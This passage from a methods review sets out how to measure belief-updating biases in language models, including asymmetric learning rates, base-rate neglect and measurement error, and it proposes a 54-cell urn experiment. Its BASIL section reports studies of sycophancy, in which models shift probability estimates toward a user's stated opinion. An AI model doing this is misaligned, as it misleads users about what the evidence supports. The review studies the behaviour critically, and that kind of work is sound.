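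They then fitted a standard psychological model of learning to the choices:

new value = old value + learning rate × (payout − old value)

The value is what the player expects a machine to pay, and the term in parentheses is the surprise. Schubert and colleagues allowed separate learning rates for payouts above and below expectation. The rates were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a value of 0.50 would rise to 0.94 after one win but fall only to 0.45 after one loss. People playing the same game also have a higher rate for good surprises, but the gap is smaller.

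Learning rates are related to gamma. When a payout either arrives or doesn't, a Bayesian's learning rates for good and bad surprises are equal at each step. Suppose a machine pays out either 75% or 25% of the time, and the reasoner gives a probability of 0.75 to the generous type. Its estimated chance of a win is then 0.625. A win raises this to 0.70, a fifth of the way to 1, and a loss lowers it to 0.50, a fifth of the way to 0. These fractions are the learning rates, and they are equal for any prior because a Bayesian's next estimate must, on average, equal its current one. If the reasoner hopes for a generous machine and has a gamma of −0.5, the rate for losses drops to 0.09 while the rate for wins stays at 0.20.

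But unequal rates don't imply a gamma below 0. In this example, a kappa of −0.5 gives the same two rates, and an alpha of 0.5 with no other bias gives 0.12 for wins and 0.09 for losses. The learning formula also ties the weight on new evidence to the weight on old beliefs, because the old value's weight is one minus the learning rate. So we can't tell from a rate of 0.87 whether the player over-reacts to wins or forgets what came before them.

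The researchers also inferred the learning rates from Claude's choices instead of asking for its beliefs. A player that tends to repeat its last choice will stay with a machine after a loss, which can look like a low learning rate for bad surprises when the model is fitted. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process might produce the pattern.

One of their own results strengthens this doubt. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) from scratch to earn as much as possible in these games, which tends to produce nearly Bayes-optimal players. The rates fitted to these transformers showed the same asymmetry, and Schubert and colleagues suggest that the bias may therefore be rational. But exact Bayesian beliefs have equal rates for good and bad news, so the fitted rates could instead reflect how skilled players choose machines rather than how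 they weigh the news.

### Unchosen machines and other players

In a second game, the prompt also gave the payout that the unchosen machine would have produced. For that machine the asymmetry reversed, and Claude learned more from losses than from wins. A general bias toward high payouts can't explain this, since it would give wins more weight on both machines. Instead, Claude learned more from outcomes that suggested it had chosen correctly. Schubert and colleagues found that a model with two learning rates, one for outcomes that support the choice and one for outcomes that count against it, fitted better than a model with four.

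This fits a gamma below 0 if the preferred outcome is having chosen well. It fits a kappa below 0 equally well, because a player usually chooses the machine it already believes is better.

A third game mixed Claude's own plays with plays the prompt attributed to someone else. For Claude's own plays, the rates were 0.35 after good surprises and 0.08 after bad ones. For the other player's plays, a single rate for both kinds of surprise fit best. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry requires agency, meaning the outcome has to follow from the model's own choice.

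Prior-consistent weighting could produce this result too. The other player used both machines equally often, whereas Claude mostly played the one it favored. A reasoner with a negative kappa learns more from wins on the machine it favors and more from losses on the other. If both machines were played equally often, these effects would roughly cancel out, whoever was playing. A test for agency would need to compare Claude's plays with the other player's on the same machine, at the same level of prior belief.

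### A user's opinion

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, studied something close to the fourth candidate, the user's wish. The models they tested estimated how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether a behavior was acceptable in a given country. Each model gave an estimate after seeing some evidence, again when the prompt added that a named person believed in one outcome, and again when the prompt said the user believed in it ("I believe").

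The named person is a control for information. If an opinion is evidence, a reasoner should respond to it whoever holds it, so the extra shift for the user's opinion is a better measure of sycophancy than the total shift. These are the average shifts in log-odds when models gave a single stated probability:

| Model | Shift for a named person's opinion | Extra shift for the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
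| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Starting from 50%, a shift of 1.16 raises the probability to 76%, while a shift of 0.07 raises it to only 52%. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift came from being given an opinion, regardless of whose it was, and a study without the named person would have counted all of it as sycophancy. The size of the shifts also depends on how the model's probability is measured. When Atwell and colleagues sampled five answers instead of one, the extra shift for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

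These shifts measure a lean toward the user's view, not gamma. The opinion always supported the outcome in question, and the analysis doesn't compare how heavily models weighed evidence for and against that outcome. A model could move every answer 0.3 toward the user while weighing all the evidence correctly. To estimate gamma, an experimenter would have to combine each wish with evidence on both sides. A model may also take users to be better informed than strangers, which would make some of the extra shift reasonable.

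The second half of *BASIL* tests whether the user's opinion moves a model away from its own Bayesian update. Atwell and colleagues had each model state its prior for an outcome X, the probability of the evidence E if X is true, and the probability of E if X is false. They then used Bayes' rule to compute the posterior these numbers imply. For example, if a model states a prior of 0.6 and likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.2, its posterior should be 0.79. This method requires no external correct answer, so it works for moral questions. However, it tests only whether a model's numbers are consistent, and bad likelihoods can make a sensible posterior look wrong.

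The models were inconsistent even without the user's opinion. Their typical error (the root mean square) ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the opinion changed the error by between −3 and +6 points, so the opinion accounted for only a small part of it.

Atwell and colleagues emphasize that sycophancy raises the error when a model has moved too far and usually lowers it when the model has moved too little. If the model in the example had answered 0.70, a user's opinion that pushed it to 0.78 would make it almost exactly right, but for a bad reason. The first half of the finding is true by construction, because Atwell and colleagues selected cases in which the answer was already above the Bayesian one and the opinion raised it further, which can only increase the error.

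They also trained Llama 3.2 1B on the answers it gave that were closest to its own Bayesian posterior. The extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a named person's opinion rose from about 0 to 0.66. The training seems to have made the model treat the two sources more alike without making it much less responsive to opinions.

### Human motivated-reasoning studies, rerun on models

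Motivated reasoning is the broader tendency to process information in a way that leads to a desired conclusion. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four experiments on political opinion with ten models. In one of the original experiments, people read a summary of a 2007 US energy law. Some were told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which made them side with their party more. Telling others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law had no such effect.

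The models didn't reproduce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues ranked the experimental conditions by average support for the policy, once for people and once for each model, and correlated each model's ranking with the human one. The highest correlation in any study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and most were much lower.

This doesn't show that gamma is 0. The models rated their support for a policy on a numerical scale, and there is no correct amount for an argument to change such a rating. A model could also have a strong bias unlike the human one, or match people closely because both respond to good arguments. Most of the tests didn't assign the model a political party, so asking it to justify its affiliation may not have created a preference.

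Earlier studies had found motivated reasoning in models assigned a persona, which fits this last explanation. But Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic profiles in one of the four experiments, and the results still didn't match those of people. It is therefore unclear whether a persona gives a model a preference or only a style of answering.

Refusals further complicate the comparison. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered often enough to be included in all four studies. Some models' refusal rates also depended on the experimental condition. In the energy-law study, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Claude Haiku models varied with the type of motivation. If a model refuses mainly when the prompt mentions party loyalty, the remaining answers are a selected sample, and their average can change even if the model weighs the arguments the same way.

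## An experiment that separates the four biases

In the red-ball problem, urn A has a prior of 0.8 and the signal against it is 4 to 1. If a reasoner answers 0.6 instead of 0.5, any of several biases could be responsible, but two more questions narrow the possibilities. One keeps the prior and reverses the signal, and the other keeps the signal and makes the prior even. In this table, each explanation's parameters are the ones that produce 0.6 in the first column:

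| Explanation | Prior 0.8, signal against A | Prior 0.8, signal for A | Prior 0.5, signal against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bayesian) | 0.500 | 0.941 | 0.200 |
| Under-reaction (alpha 0.71) | 0.600 | 0.914 | 0.273 |
| Prior overweighting (beta 1.29) | 0.600 | 0.960 | 0.200 |
| Prior-consistent weighting (kappa −0.29) | 0.600 | 0.941 | 0.200 |
| Asymmetric updating (gamma −0.29, A preferred) | 0.600 | 0.941 | 0.273 |
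| Base-rate neglect and under-reaction (beta 0.70, alpha 0.41) | 0.600 | 0.823 | 0.362 |
| Constant lean toward A (c 0.41) | 0.600 | 0.960 | 0.273 |

Each explanation predicts a different pair of answers in the last two columns, so three questions are enough to identify the reasoner's problem if it has exactly one of these.

Some of the gaps are small, though. Prior overweighting and prior-consistent weighting differ only in the middle column, by less than two percentage points. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of five points, an experimenter needs about 55 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 0.941 and 0.960, but only four for the gap between 0.200 and 0.273. If the model rounds to the nearest 5%, both 0.941 and 0.960 become 95%, and no number of samples will distinguish them.

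A weaker signal makes some biases easier to see and others harder. With a 60%-accurate signal for A at a prior of 0.8, prior overweighting gives 0.900 and prior-consistent weighting gives 0.857, a gap more than twice as large as with the strong signal. But under-reaction gives 0.842, which is closer to the Bayesian answer of 0.857 than it was with the strong signal and so harder to detect, which is why an experiment needs both signal strengths.

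Three answers also can't separate mixtures of biases, because the extended equation has five parameters. For example, a reasoner with three biases (an alpha of 0.71, a beta of 1.29 and a gamma of +0.29) and no prior-consistent weighting gives the same three answers as the one with a kappa of −0.29.

### When different biases give the same answers

Adding questions helps only if they vary the right things. A design with priors of 0.2 and 0.8 and 80%-accurate signals for each urn can't isolate prior-consistent weighting, although it looks balanced. A reasoner with a kappa of −0.29 and one with an alpha of 0.85 and a beta of 1.15 give the same answers to all four questions. At the prior of 0.8, both answer 0.941 after a signal for A and 0.600 after a signal against it. At the prior of 0.2, they answer 0.400 and 0.059. They differ at an even prior, where a signal against A takes the first to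 0.200 and the second to 0.234.

The example also shows that a regression that leaves out a bias can attribute its effects to other biases. A Grether regression has no term for kappa, so an experimenter who used one would conclude that the first reasoner under-reacts to evidence and overweights its prior. The regression would fit the four answers perfectly, so the experimenter could not tell from the results that this conclusion was wrong.

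An experiment can't separate kappa and gamma if the prior always favors the preferred outcome, because D and B are then the same in every trial. An even prior is enough to separate them, since bad news then doesn't contradict the prior, but a prior against the preferred outcome gives a sharper test.

A constant lean can imitate asymmetric updating if every signal has the same strength. Start at an even prior, with A preferred, and let L be the size of the log-likelihood ratio. Good news raises the log-odds by alpha × L + c. Bad news lowers them by (alpha + gamma) × L − c. The difference between the two movements is:

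fall after bad news − rise after good news = gamma × L − 2c

For an 80%-accurate signal, L is 1.39, and this difference is −0.42 in two cases: when gamma is −0.3 and c is 0, and when gamma is 0 and c is 0.21. For a 60%-accurate signal, L is 0.41, and the difference shrinks to −0.12 if gamma is the cause but stays at −0.42 if the lean, c, is the cause. With neutral evidence, L is 0 and only the lean is left. Alpha cancels out of the formula, so the comparison works even if alpha falls as signals get stronger, as it does in people.

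A model's lean toward urn A could come from the urn's label, its position in the prompt, or the prize it pays. Moving the prize to urn B tests whether the prize is the cause.

Merely naming an urn could also make a model favor it, as Gemma's reaction to the 50%-accurate adviser suggested. Suppose a signal adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the urn it names, on top of a correct update. Alpha would then appear to be 1.74 for 60%-accurate signals and 1.22 for 80%-accurate ones. The added amount is the same at both accuracies, but it looks like over-reaction that is strongest for weak evidence. Signals with 50% accuracy reveal the effect because they should not change the model's beliefs at all.

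### The full design

An experiment that avoids all these problems varies four things:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Prior for urn A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Accuracy of the signal | 50%, 60%, 80% |
| Urn the signal names | A, B |
| Urn that pays a prize | A, B, neither |

Every setting occurs with every other, which makes 54 cells. The regression is the extended equation with two more terms:

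posterior log-odds = c + h × P + m × S + beta × prior log-odds + (alpha + kappa × D + gamma × B) × log-likelihood ratio

P is 1 if urn A pays the prize, −1 if urn B does and 0 if neither does, so h measures wishful thinking. S is 1 if the signal names A and −1 if it names B, so m measures the effect of an urn being named. For a Bayesian reasoner, h and m are both 0.

The parameters come out one after another:

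1. With no prize and a 50%-accurate signal, only c, m and beta affect the answer. The gap between naming A and naming B is 2m. Averaging over the two, the answer at the even prior gives c, and the change in log-odds from one prior to another gives beta.
2. With no prize and an even prior, the 60% and 80% signals give alpha, separately for each strength, once c and m are known.
3. With no prize and an uneven prior, the difference between the weights on contrary and agreeing signals gives kappa.
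4. Moving the prize from B to A, with the prior and signal unchanged, changes the log-odds by 2h − gamma × L. The 50% signals give h, and the others then give gamma.

In practice, an experimenter would fit all 54 cells at once to use the data more efficiently, but the step-by-step comparisons are still a useful check. For example, beta estimated from the 50% signals should match beta estimated from the informative ones. If it doesn't, the model may discount its prior only when it gets real evidence, and a single prior weight can't describe it.

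Another kind of neutral evidence, an irrelevant passage, tests whether extra text alone changes a belief. Li and colleagues used a description of a town library in an experiment where they wrote a belief directly into a model's internal activations. The belief survived the library passage in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, so extra text alone did not remove it. After sixteen coin tosses, however, at most 12% of the belief remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen. When the models had instead formed a belief by reading a record of tosses, 42% and 43% remained.

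A pair of equally strong signals, one for each urn, is also neutral overall. A Bayesian at 0.8 stays there, but a reasoner with a kappa of −0.29 rises to 0.857 because it discounts the signal against A. A reasoner with a beta of 1.29 also rises to 0.857, but it rises after a 50%-accurate signal too, which the reasoner with the negative kappa does not. The pair is useful when the language model might distrust the source. In Noor and Yang's model of limited trust, opposing signals leave the belief unchanged if the reasoner's doubts are independent of its prior and favor neither claim.

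Everything else about the message should stay the same across cells. Kawada and Kellis found that the weight on the prior depends on whether a tool or a user sends the message, so an experiment that used tools for strong signals and users for weak ones couldn't separate the effect of the sender from the effect of signal strength.

### How close existing experiments come

The closest human precedent is Barron's urn experiment. But all the signals had the same accuracy, unequal prizes always favored urn A, and each participant faced only one set of prizes. The regression also has no term for kappa, so some prior-consistent weighting could have ended up in the prior weight, which Barron calls "confirmatory bias" when it is above 1.

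One of Barron's comparisons needs no regression and would transfer easily to language models. Suppose A pays the prize. A prior of 1/3 for A followed by a signal for A mirrors a prior of 2/3 for A followed by a signal for B. If a reasoner gives good and bad news equal weight and has no lean, its two final probabilities for A add up to 1, whatever its alpha, beta and kappa. If they don't, it has an asymmetry or a lean, and a neutral signal can show which.

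Chan and colleagues varied the prior from 0% to 90% and used tests with 60% or 80% accuracy. For every prior except 0%, they asked for an answer after each of the two possible test results, but they showed each person only one accuracy to avoid confusion. Coutts assigned the $80 prizes at random, which prevents a person's existing views from determining what they want to be true, but the prize always depended on the event happening.

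Zeng and Zhang (2026) ran the closest experiment on a language model, in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*. They gave Qwen3-8B records of intensive-care patients and asked how likely each patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. In one test, they kept the model's previous estimate fixed and made the new respiratory measurements better or worse by a small, moderate or large amount. In another, they kept the measurements fixed and set the previous estimate to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

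A large deterioration raised the estimated risk by 45 percentage points, while an equally large improvement lowered it by 26. Neutral evidence didn't change the estimate, so the model wasn't just raising the risk whenever it received new evidence.

An estimate that starts low has more room to rise than to fall, so Zeng and Zhang divided each rise by the distance to 100% and each fall by the distance to 0%. Worsening evidence still had more effect when the change was moderate or large. But this correction makes even a Bayesian look biased. At a risk of 20%, 4-to-1 evidence raises the estimate to 50%, which is 0.38 of the distance to 100%, and equally strong evidence in the other direction lowers it to 6%, which is 0.71 of the distance to 0%. The Bayesian would therefore appear to favor good news by 0.33 at a risk of 20%, and bad news by the same amount at a risk of 80%.

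The model favored bad news by 0.32 in the group of patients with the lowest previous estimates and by only 0.04 to 0.07 in the other three. In log-odds, the asymmetry may therefore be larger than it looks for low-risk patients and could reverse for high-risk ones. Base-rate neglect would have this effect, because it pulls estimates toward 50% from both ends. But it should also have changed the estimates after neutral evidence, which stayed the same.

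Crossing the previous estimate with the measurements would help to settle this, but Zeng and Zhang varied them separately. They also had no likelihood ratios for the measurements, so a deterioration may have been stronger evidence than the matching improvement. The experiment didn't change which outcome the model might prefer, so the asymmetry doesn't identify gamma.

### Asking for a whole distribution

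Gonzalez-Fernandez asks fewer questions by getting more information from each answer. People report a whole distribution instead of a single probability, so each answer shows how sure they are as well as what they expect.

The distribution describes the unknown share of red balls in an urn, and it belongs to a standard family called beta distributions (the name has no connection with the prior weight beta). Two numbers, a and b, define it. Both are 1 for somebody who considers every share equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, each red ball adds 1 to a and each blue ball adds 1 to b, so a − 1 and b − 1 act as counts of the balls seen so far. With an evidence weight and a prior weight, one update gives two equations:

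new a − 1 = alpha × red balls + beta × (old a − 1)

new b − 1 = alpha × blue balls + beta × (old b − 1)

For example, suppose a person's first belief is equivalent to having seen 2 red balls and 6 blue ones, and they then see 4 red and 1 blue. A Bayesian would expect 46.7% of the balls to be red, but this person says 54.5%. Over-reacting to the new evidence (an alpha of 1.93) or neglecting the prior (a beta of 0.5) would each produce that answer. We can tell which it was from the spread of the person's distribution. An over-reactor believes they have seen a lot of evidence, so they report a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, while someone who neglects the prior has discarded evidence and reports a wider one of 14.

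The same approach can separate a general over-reaction from confirmation bias, which the model represents with an extra term that depends on how far the draws are from the prior's average. The term adds the same amount to a and b, so after 4 red balls and 1 blue one, with correct weight on the prior, the rise in a minus the rise in b is 3 × alpha. Any part of the rises that alpha doesn't explain is the confirmation effect. This effect differs slightly from kappa, because a negative kappa shrinks the contrary evidence in proportion, whereas this term takes equal amounts off both counts.

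Ten updates generally give ten equations if people report single probabilities and twenty if they report distributions. Either way, the experimenter has to vary the prizes and the sequences of balls to measure their effects.

In the experiment, 88 people each judged 30 urns. For each urn, they saw one to three balls and set two sliders, one for the percentage of red balls they expected and one for their uncertainty. Then they saw three, five or seven more balls from the same urn and set the sliders again. The first settings served as the prior. For half of the urns, people earned one cent for every red ball the urn contained, which gave them a reason to hope for red.

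Gonzalez-Fernandez first fitted a model with only evidence weights and prior weights, then one that also allowed for confirmation bias, preferences and streaks. These are the estimates for the whole group, with standard errors in parentheses. A Bayesian would have 1 in every row.

| Weight on | Two kinds of bias | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Red balls | 37.2 (11.7) | 1.8 (42.1) |
| Blue balls | 76.2 (32.0) | 69.4 (60.3) |
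| Prior, in the equation for a | 0.017 (0.020) | 0.005 (0.026) |
| Prior, in the equation for b | −0.0002 (0.019) | −0.0006 (0.019) |

In the full model, only the neglect of the prior remains statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that there was no over-reaction, because the weight on blue balls hardly fell. It lost significance mainly because its standard error nearly doubled.

The estimates are also too extreme to take literally, since nobody treats one blue ball as 76. The models explain less than half a percent of the variation in the reports. Gonzalez-Fernandez suggests that different people's biases cancel out. The uncertainty slider may also be part of the reason. For a belief centered on 50%, reducing the standard deviation from 10 points to 1 raises *a* from 12 to about 1,250, so a few very confident reports could dominate the regression.

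A conventional Grether regression on the same data gives more believable estimates. Gonzalez-Fernandez converted each distribution into a probability that at least half the balls were red and found an alpha of 2.20 and a beta of 0.68. The regression explains 56% of the variation, but it has no terms for streaks or prizes, so it can't be used to measure how much of the over-reaction they would explain.

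The results for individuals are better evidence. Separate regressions for each person explain more than half of the variation on average. Gonzalez-Fernandez then added the other kinds of bias one at a time and counted how often an earlier diagnosis disappeared. Diagnoses of over-reaction disappeared in 32.5% of these comparisons, and diagnoses of base-rate neglect in 1.9%. Adding streaks had the largest effect, removing 75 of 143 diagnoses of over-reaction, mostly because the estimates moved closer to 1 rather than because they became less precise.

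So a good part of what looked like general over-reaction was a reaction to streaks, but about 27% of people still over-reacted in the full model. In the same model, 31% showed base-rate neglect and 65% showed the hot-hand fallacy. Base-rate neglect stayed stable across versions of the model, but this is harder to interpret because noise in people's first reports could make the prior weight look too low in every version.

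It is less clear how to get such a distribution from a language model. Li and colleagues ask a model how many of the next 100 tosses will be heads, and read off the probability it gives to every answer from 0 to 100. But the spread of these answers needn't match the model's uncertainty about the coin, and they used only the average answer. They measured certainty from the model's behavior instead, as the number of observations a belief was worth. They leave open whether a model can predict this number itself. Until somebody tests that, a model's own statement of how sure it is can't replace the behavioral measure.

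### Running the same model in every cell

People remember earlier questions, which limits what an experimenter can ask them. Chan and colleagues had everyone do the quick-look tasks before the longer ones, to give them less chance to form expectations about the grids. This order mixes up any effect of practice or tiredness with the effect of viewing time.

A language model can answer each of the 54 questions in a new conversation, with no memory of the other 53, so the order of the questions has no effect and every cell tests the same reasoner. An experimenter can also give a model one set of old evidence and then branch the conversation, with different new evidence in each branch, as Li and colleagues did. Chan and colleagues approximated this by asking people about both possible test results, but a person answering about the second result still remembers the first answer.

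This works only if the model stays the same. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so experimenters should record the exact version or run an open model themselves. If they can do neither, they should run the cells in random order so that an update can't affect only one condition.

Order effects within a conversation also remain. Sadhu and colleagues concluded that one Gemma model appeared to lack confirmation bias only because of the order in which they asked two questions. An experimenter should therefore vary the wording, the order of the prior and the signal, and the labels on the urns, and use every version in all 54 cells. Then, if one wording makes the model favor A by the same amount in every cell, the effect cancels when the experimenter compares cells.

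### Error bars for repeated prompts

It's easy to collect thousands of answers from a language model, but they aren't all independent observations. If a phrase in the prompt makes a model too cautious, every answer to that prompt will be too cautious.

Suppose an experimenter asks one question in 10 wordings and samples 100 answers to each. Average answers differ between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, and answers to the same wording vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.018. The correct figure is 0.096, about five times as large:

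standard error = √(0.3²/10 + 0.5²/1000) = 0.096

Even a million answers per wording would reduce it only to 0.095. Using 100 wordings with 10 answers each would reduce it to 0.034 while keeping the total at 1,000 answers.

The same reasoning applies to items, meaning the particular urns, cities or patients in the questions. The standard solution is to cluster the errors, which means treating all the answers that share an item or a wording as related. One way to do this is a bootstrap:

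1. Draw a new set of items at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and do the same for wordings.
2. Keep all the answers that belong to each chosen combination of item and wording, across all 54 cells.
3. Fit the regression and record the parameters.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the values for each parameter.

Li and colleagues drew whole records of tosses together with their wordings, 15 to 180 per cell. They also measured how much a model's answers changed with wording alone and used this to decide whether two results were effectively equal. Zeng and Zhang drew whole hospital stays, which accounts for differences between patients but not between prompts. With only three or four wordings, even a clustered error is unreliable, because so few wordings give a poor estimate of how much answers would vary across others.

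Testing many parameters also produces false positives. Gonzalez-Fernandez's full model runs 12 tests per person. If the tests were independent, a perfect Bayesian would have a 46% chance of failing at least one at the usual 5% threshold. The full model gave all but one of the 88 people a diagnosis, but 17 had none when the threshold was corrected for the number of tests.

It helps to state predictions before collecting the data. Li and colleagues derived seven predictions from their smaller models and fixed them before running the larger ones. The predictions about what a belief's weight depends on held in five of six cases, while those about the form of that dependence held in only three of eight.

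## Measurement errors that look like biases

The 54-cell design works only if the numbers it collects match the model's beliefs. Some measurement errors look just like biases. For example, random error in the measured prior resembles base-rate neglect, and answers squeezed toward 50% resemble under-reaction. Other errors hide a bias, as when a model remembers the answer to a well-known puzzle.

### Noise in the prior

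Suppose a perfect Bayesian answers many questions, and its true prior log-odds vary across them with a variance of 1. The researcher has to ask for these priors, and each reply contains random error with a variance of 0.25. The posterior rises one for one with the true prior, but the measured priors are more spread out than the true ones. The regression therefore finds:

beta = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8

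Random error in the measured prior shrinks the estimated weight on the prior toward zero, so the reasoner appears to neglect base rates. Statisticians call this attenuation. It doesn't arise when the prompt states the prior and the researcher uses that number. Purely random error in the posterior is less harmful, because it makes the estimates less precise without shifting them.

Noise can also distort alpha if the evidence tends to agree with the prior. If the true prior and the log-likelihood ratio each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the same noise gives the Bayesian a beta of 0.75 and an alpha of 1.13, so the Bayesian also seems to over-react to the evidence.

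Skipping the regression doesn't remove the error. If the priors center on 50%, a measured prior of 0.80 is too extreme on average, because the true log-odds average 1.11 instead of 1.39. A researcher who compares the posterior with the measured prior will find that a 4-to-1 signal for the claim has 0.80 times its proper effect and a 4-to-1 signal against it has 1.20 times, so the Bayesian seems to give extra weight to contrary evidence.

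The remedy is to ask for the prior twice. The two readings share the true prior but have different random errors. The second reading can then serve as an instrument for the first, which means that the regression uses only the part of the first reading that the second one predicts:

beta = covariance(second reading, posterior) / covariance(second reading, first reading)

In the example, both covariances are 1, so the estimate is 1, the correct value. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) developed techniques of this kind for experiments on people. Applying these techniques to three classic experiments, using repeated surveys of Caltech students, changed the results substantially.

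People who are asked a question again may repeat their first answer from memory, including its error, but a language model can answer each time in a new conversation, without seeing its earlier answers. Repeating a question also takes little compute. Averaging 25 readings reduces the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.01, which brings the Bayesian's beta to 0.99 without an instrument.

Neither method works if the readings share their errors. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports that some models, including Opus and Gemma, gave byte-identical answers in 40 repeats. Such a model has no random error, but the wording may still push its answer up on some questions and down on others, by the same amount in every repeat. The instrument then gives 0.8 again. The two prior questions and the posterior question should therefore each use a different wording. An error that the prior and posterior share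 pulls beta toward 1 and can hide real neglect.

Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, note that instrumental estimates are also biased, although the bias disappears as the sample grows, and argue that it is sometimes fine to ignore the noise. Whether it is fine here depends on the model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer two survey questions as 340 different respondents, ten times each. The reliability of a single answer, meaning the share of its variance that is stable across runs, was 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. These were survey answers rather than probabilities, but if a model's priors had the same reliability, these figures would be the betas of a perfect Bayesian.

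In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the same probability twice, in separate conversations. The two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. So if a small model has a lower beta than a large one, part of the gap may be noise.

Noise in the prior may also explain the low prior weights (0.20 to 0.65) that Kawada and Kellis found. To reduce a true weight of 1 to 0.65, the noise would need about half the variance of the true priors, and to reduce it to 0.20, four times their variance. The small standard errors (below 0.02) don't rule this out, because a standard error doesn't include attenuation. But the noise would shrink the weights for tools and for users by the same proportion, so it can't explain why the weights for tools were lower than those for users.

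When a second reading isn't available, a researcher can add noise to the data and check whether the diagnosis changes. Gonzalez-Fernandez added noise to people's reported uncertainty, equal to 10%, 25% or 50% of the estimated error variance. In the example above, adding 50% would lower the Bayesian's beta from 0.80 to 0.73. If a little extra noise changes a diagnosis, the noise already in the data may have caused that diagnosis.

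### Answers squeezed toward 50%

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) shows how random error can pull people's probability estimates toward the middle. In its model, people estimate a probability by recalling instances, and they sometimes misread one. If they misread each instance with probability d, a true probability p becomes, on average:

(1 − 2d) × p + d

With d at 0.1, 0.50 stays at 0.50, but 0.80 becomes 0.74 and 0.95 becomes 0.86. If a Bayesian with an even prior saw one signal and reported its belief this way, its measured alpha would be 0.80 for a 60%-accurate signal, 0.75 for an 80%-accurate one and 0.62 for a 95%-accurate one. Squeezed answers therefore look like under-reaction, and their alpha falls as signals get stronger, the same decline that Augenblick and colleagues found. Squeezing can't explain the over-reaction to weak signals in the same data, because it never makes an answer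 more extreme.

Whether beta also falls depends on whether the regression uses stated or measured priors. If a readout multiplies all log-odds by 0.75, a regression on the priors stated in the prompt gives 0.75 for both alpha and beta. A regression on priors measured with the same readout gives an alpha of 0.75 but a beta of 1, because the readout shrinks the prior and the posterior by the same factor.

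A researcher can measure the squeeze by asking for probabilities that require no updating. If an urn holds 38 red balls and 2 blue ones and the model gives 0.86 as the chance of drawing red, the readout has squeezed 0.95 to 0.86. The researcher can then correct other answers accordingly. The same check works for a judge model that scores beliefs from text. The correction assumes that the squeeze is the same for probabilities the model infers as for those it can calculate from the prompt, which may not be true. A uniform squeeze doesn't affect the ratio of weights that Li and colleagues use.

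Squeezing also shows why error in the posterior can be harmful, because the error's size and direction depend on the belief. *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable* (2020) found error of this general kind in data on people's beliefs. People updated cautiously after both experimental treatments when the analysis allowed for the error, but their responses looked much more asymmetric when it was ignored.

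### Answers stuck at 0% and 100%

The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so a regression can't use them. Researchers often replace these answers with numbers just inside the range. For example, in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) lowered every answer above 99.5% to 99.5%, and similarly raised very low answers to a minimum, before estimating the weight on the base rate.

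The choice of limit can determine the result. Suppose a model answers 100% after a 95%-accurate signal at an even prior. Its alpha is 1.80 with a limit of 99.5% and 3.13 with a limit of 99.99%. A prior at the ceiling causes the opposite error, because a model that already answers 100% can't go higher and so seems to ignore supporting evidence.

A small error in a probability changes the log-odds more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model's repeated judgments vary most in the middle of the range and least near the ends, which partly offsets this effect. But if their variance is proportional to p(1−p), as it is for a proportion in a random sample, the standard deviation in log-odds is still 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%.

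Extreme likelihoods can ruin a test. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a set of 2019 experiments by Cao and colleagues, to see whether models use base rates about men and women but condemn a person who does the same.

In one task, a man and a woman work for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The model estimates the chance that each is the pilot, then estimates it again after being told that one of them recently communicated with air traffic control. It also gives the percentage of pilots and of flight attendants who communicate with air traffic control. Vitali and Banaji combined these percentages with the first estimate to calculate the posterior that Bayes' rule requires.

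The models almost always put the figure for flight attendants at 0%. As a result, 99.0% of GPT-4o's implied likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, and the required posterior was 100% whatever the prior. A reasoner that ignored its prior (a beta of 0) would pass this test, and so would one with an alpha of 0.1, because a tenth of infinity is still infinite. The task also can't show whether the models use their beliefs about men and women in these jobs, because under Bayes' rule those beliefs don't affect the answer when the ratio is infinite.

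Vitali and Banaji report the ceiling and use rank-based tests, which can handle extreme values but can't recover the lost information. They conclude that the models perform the Bayesian task well. The models moved in the right direction, and 75.4% of GPT-4o's posteriors and 89.3% of Claude's were at least 95%, but this doesn't show that they weighted the prior or the evidence correctly.

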